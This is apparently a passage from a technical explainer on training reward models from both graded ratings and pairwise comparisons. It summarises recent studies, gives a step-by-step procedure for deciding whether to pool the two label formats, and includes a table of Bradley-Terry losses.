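All this assumes that money measures a single utility in the same way for every prompt. If the spelling and health examples are typical, how often people agree and how much they care are different quantities, and a noise scale can't reconcile them. A developer with both kinds of label should check that assumption before combining them into one score.

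### Reward models for ordered labels

Graded comparisons such as "slightly better" show how strong a preference is without requiring annotators to give a number. To train on them, developers often choose fixed weights or margins, as Wang and colleagues did. Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn thresholds, as in the rating term of the joint loss, but apply them to the difference between two rewards. They trained three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3, which both record preferences on seven levels.

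The version with symmetric thresholds had the best average in 7 of 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, which is a decent record but less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. The benefit was clearer for predicting preference strength. On 448 held-out pairs, the model came within one level of the human label 72.5 percent of the time, compared with 48.7 percent for the best result from adding thresholds to an already trained reward model.

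Shifting the training labels by one level hardly changed RewardBench scores because the thresholds moved to compensate. Thresholds should therefore also compensate for a consistent difference in how two groups use a scale. They can't correct for a difference in which response people prefer, because the method assumes that every grade reflects one underlying score gap.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) comes closer to combining the formats. Its reward model predicts a probability for each possible rating of a response, then uses these to compute the probability that one response beats another, as in the earlier worked example with rounded ratings. The same model can therefore be trained on both comparisons and labels of "good", "normal" or "bad".

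Adding these quality labels raised the average on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 points for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. When the average includes RewardBench, three of the four models scored slightly lower with the labels. The gain is therefore small at best, though the paper prefers the average without RewardBench because of known contamination. This design can represent how much raters disagree about each response, which a single score can't do, but it still assumes that both kinds of label come from one set of rating probabilities.

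### Collecting both formats on a fixed budget

A developer who has not yet collected labels can ask for both comparisons and ratings. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, treat a rating as a comparison between the item and an imaginary item of neutral quality, whose score the model learns. This lets them use one loss for both kinds of label.

The tests used simulated data with 100 items. When the simulation chose items and pairs at random, comparisons alone did slightly better than a mixture of comparisons and ratings. Mixing helped when accuracy on the best items mattered most and early ratings determined which items to compare. In one such setting, where a comparison cost eight times as much as a rating, a weighted correlation with the true scores rose from about 0.6 with either format alone to over 0.9 with a mixture. Any split that gave each format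 at least a tenth of the budget worked about equally well.

That budget allows 1,000 ratings of every item, far more than a reward-model dataset contains. The simulation also generated both formats from the same scores, so it can't show whether people's ratings and comparisons come from the same scores.

Goldberger and Rudi make the same assumption but let the formats differ in accuracy and cost. Their method, also tested in simulation, chooses each question based on earlier answers. It tends to use thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings to find the promising items and comparisons to order them. They warn that ratings can look more informative than they are, because they partly measure the average quality of all the items, which doesn't help to pick the best ones.

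*MAVRL* (2026) also found that ratings and comparisons gave different information about the reward, in this case in a simulated grid world. Ratings reliably identified the goal but gave little information about the squares around it. Comparisons covered more of the grid but sometimes assigned a high reward to squares that were only on the way to the goal. Training on both, along with demonstrations and stop signals, closely recovered the true reward.

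### A decision procedure

The p-value alone is a poor guide to training, because it depends on the number of labels as well as on the difference between the formats. A better procedure also uses the size and kind of the difference:

1. Before training, set aside some prompts with labels in both formats, and choose the largest difference that would be acceptable.
2. Estimate the difference and its upper confidence limit. If the limit is below the acceptable difference, pool the labels, even if the p-value is small.
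3. Otherwise, run the noise-scale test and compare the formats within groups, such as coding prompts or pairs with one much longer response. If a noise scale explains the difference, use it, or use the joint loss if the original ratings are available.
4. If one format consistently favours a certain kind of response, keep the formats apart, at least for the prompts where this happens.
5. Train the chosen model alongside one model for each format alone, and check them all on the held-out labels of both formats.

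If the results are unclear, a separate noise scale is a sensible default. It adds one parameter, $c$. If the formats are equally noisy, $c$ will be close to 1 and the model will be almost the same as simple pooling.

Step 5 needs both formats because evaluation tends to favour the format used in training. It also needs both accuracy and average loss, as the earlier example with 100 labels per pair shows. The table gives the average logistic loss of four Bradley-Terry fits on that example's labels. Held-out labels in the same proportions would give the same figures.

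| Model | Loss on direct comparisons | Loss on ratings-derived comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparisons only | 0.554 | 0.693 |
| Ratings-derived comparisons only | 0.588 | 0.655 |
| Simple pooling | 0.563 | 0.664 |
| Pooling with a noise scale | 0.554 | 0.655 |

All four models rank A, B and C in the same order, so they all have an accuracy of 75 percent on the direct comparisons and 63 percent on the ratings-derived labels. The second accuracy is lower because those labels are noisier, not because the preferences differ. But the model trained on direct comparisons is too confident about the ratings-derived labels, and its loss on them is 0.693, the same as predicting 50 percent every time. The model with the noise scale avoids this overconfidence and matches the loss of the better single-format model in each column.

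If accuracy on one format falls when the developer adds the other format's labels to the training data, a noise scale won't help, and the developer should consider separate outputs. If two reward models pick different winners on 10 percent of pairs, detecting a two-point difference in accuracy with 80 percent power takes about 2,000 held-out labels in a format. Labels used to set $c$, $\alpha$ or $\lambda$ can't also be used for this final check, so the developer needs to split the held-out prompts in two before starting.
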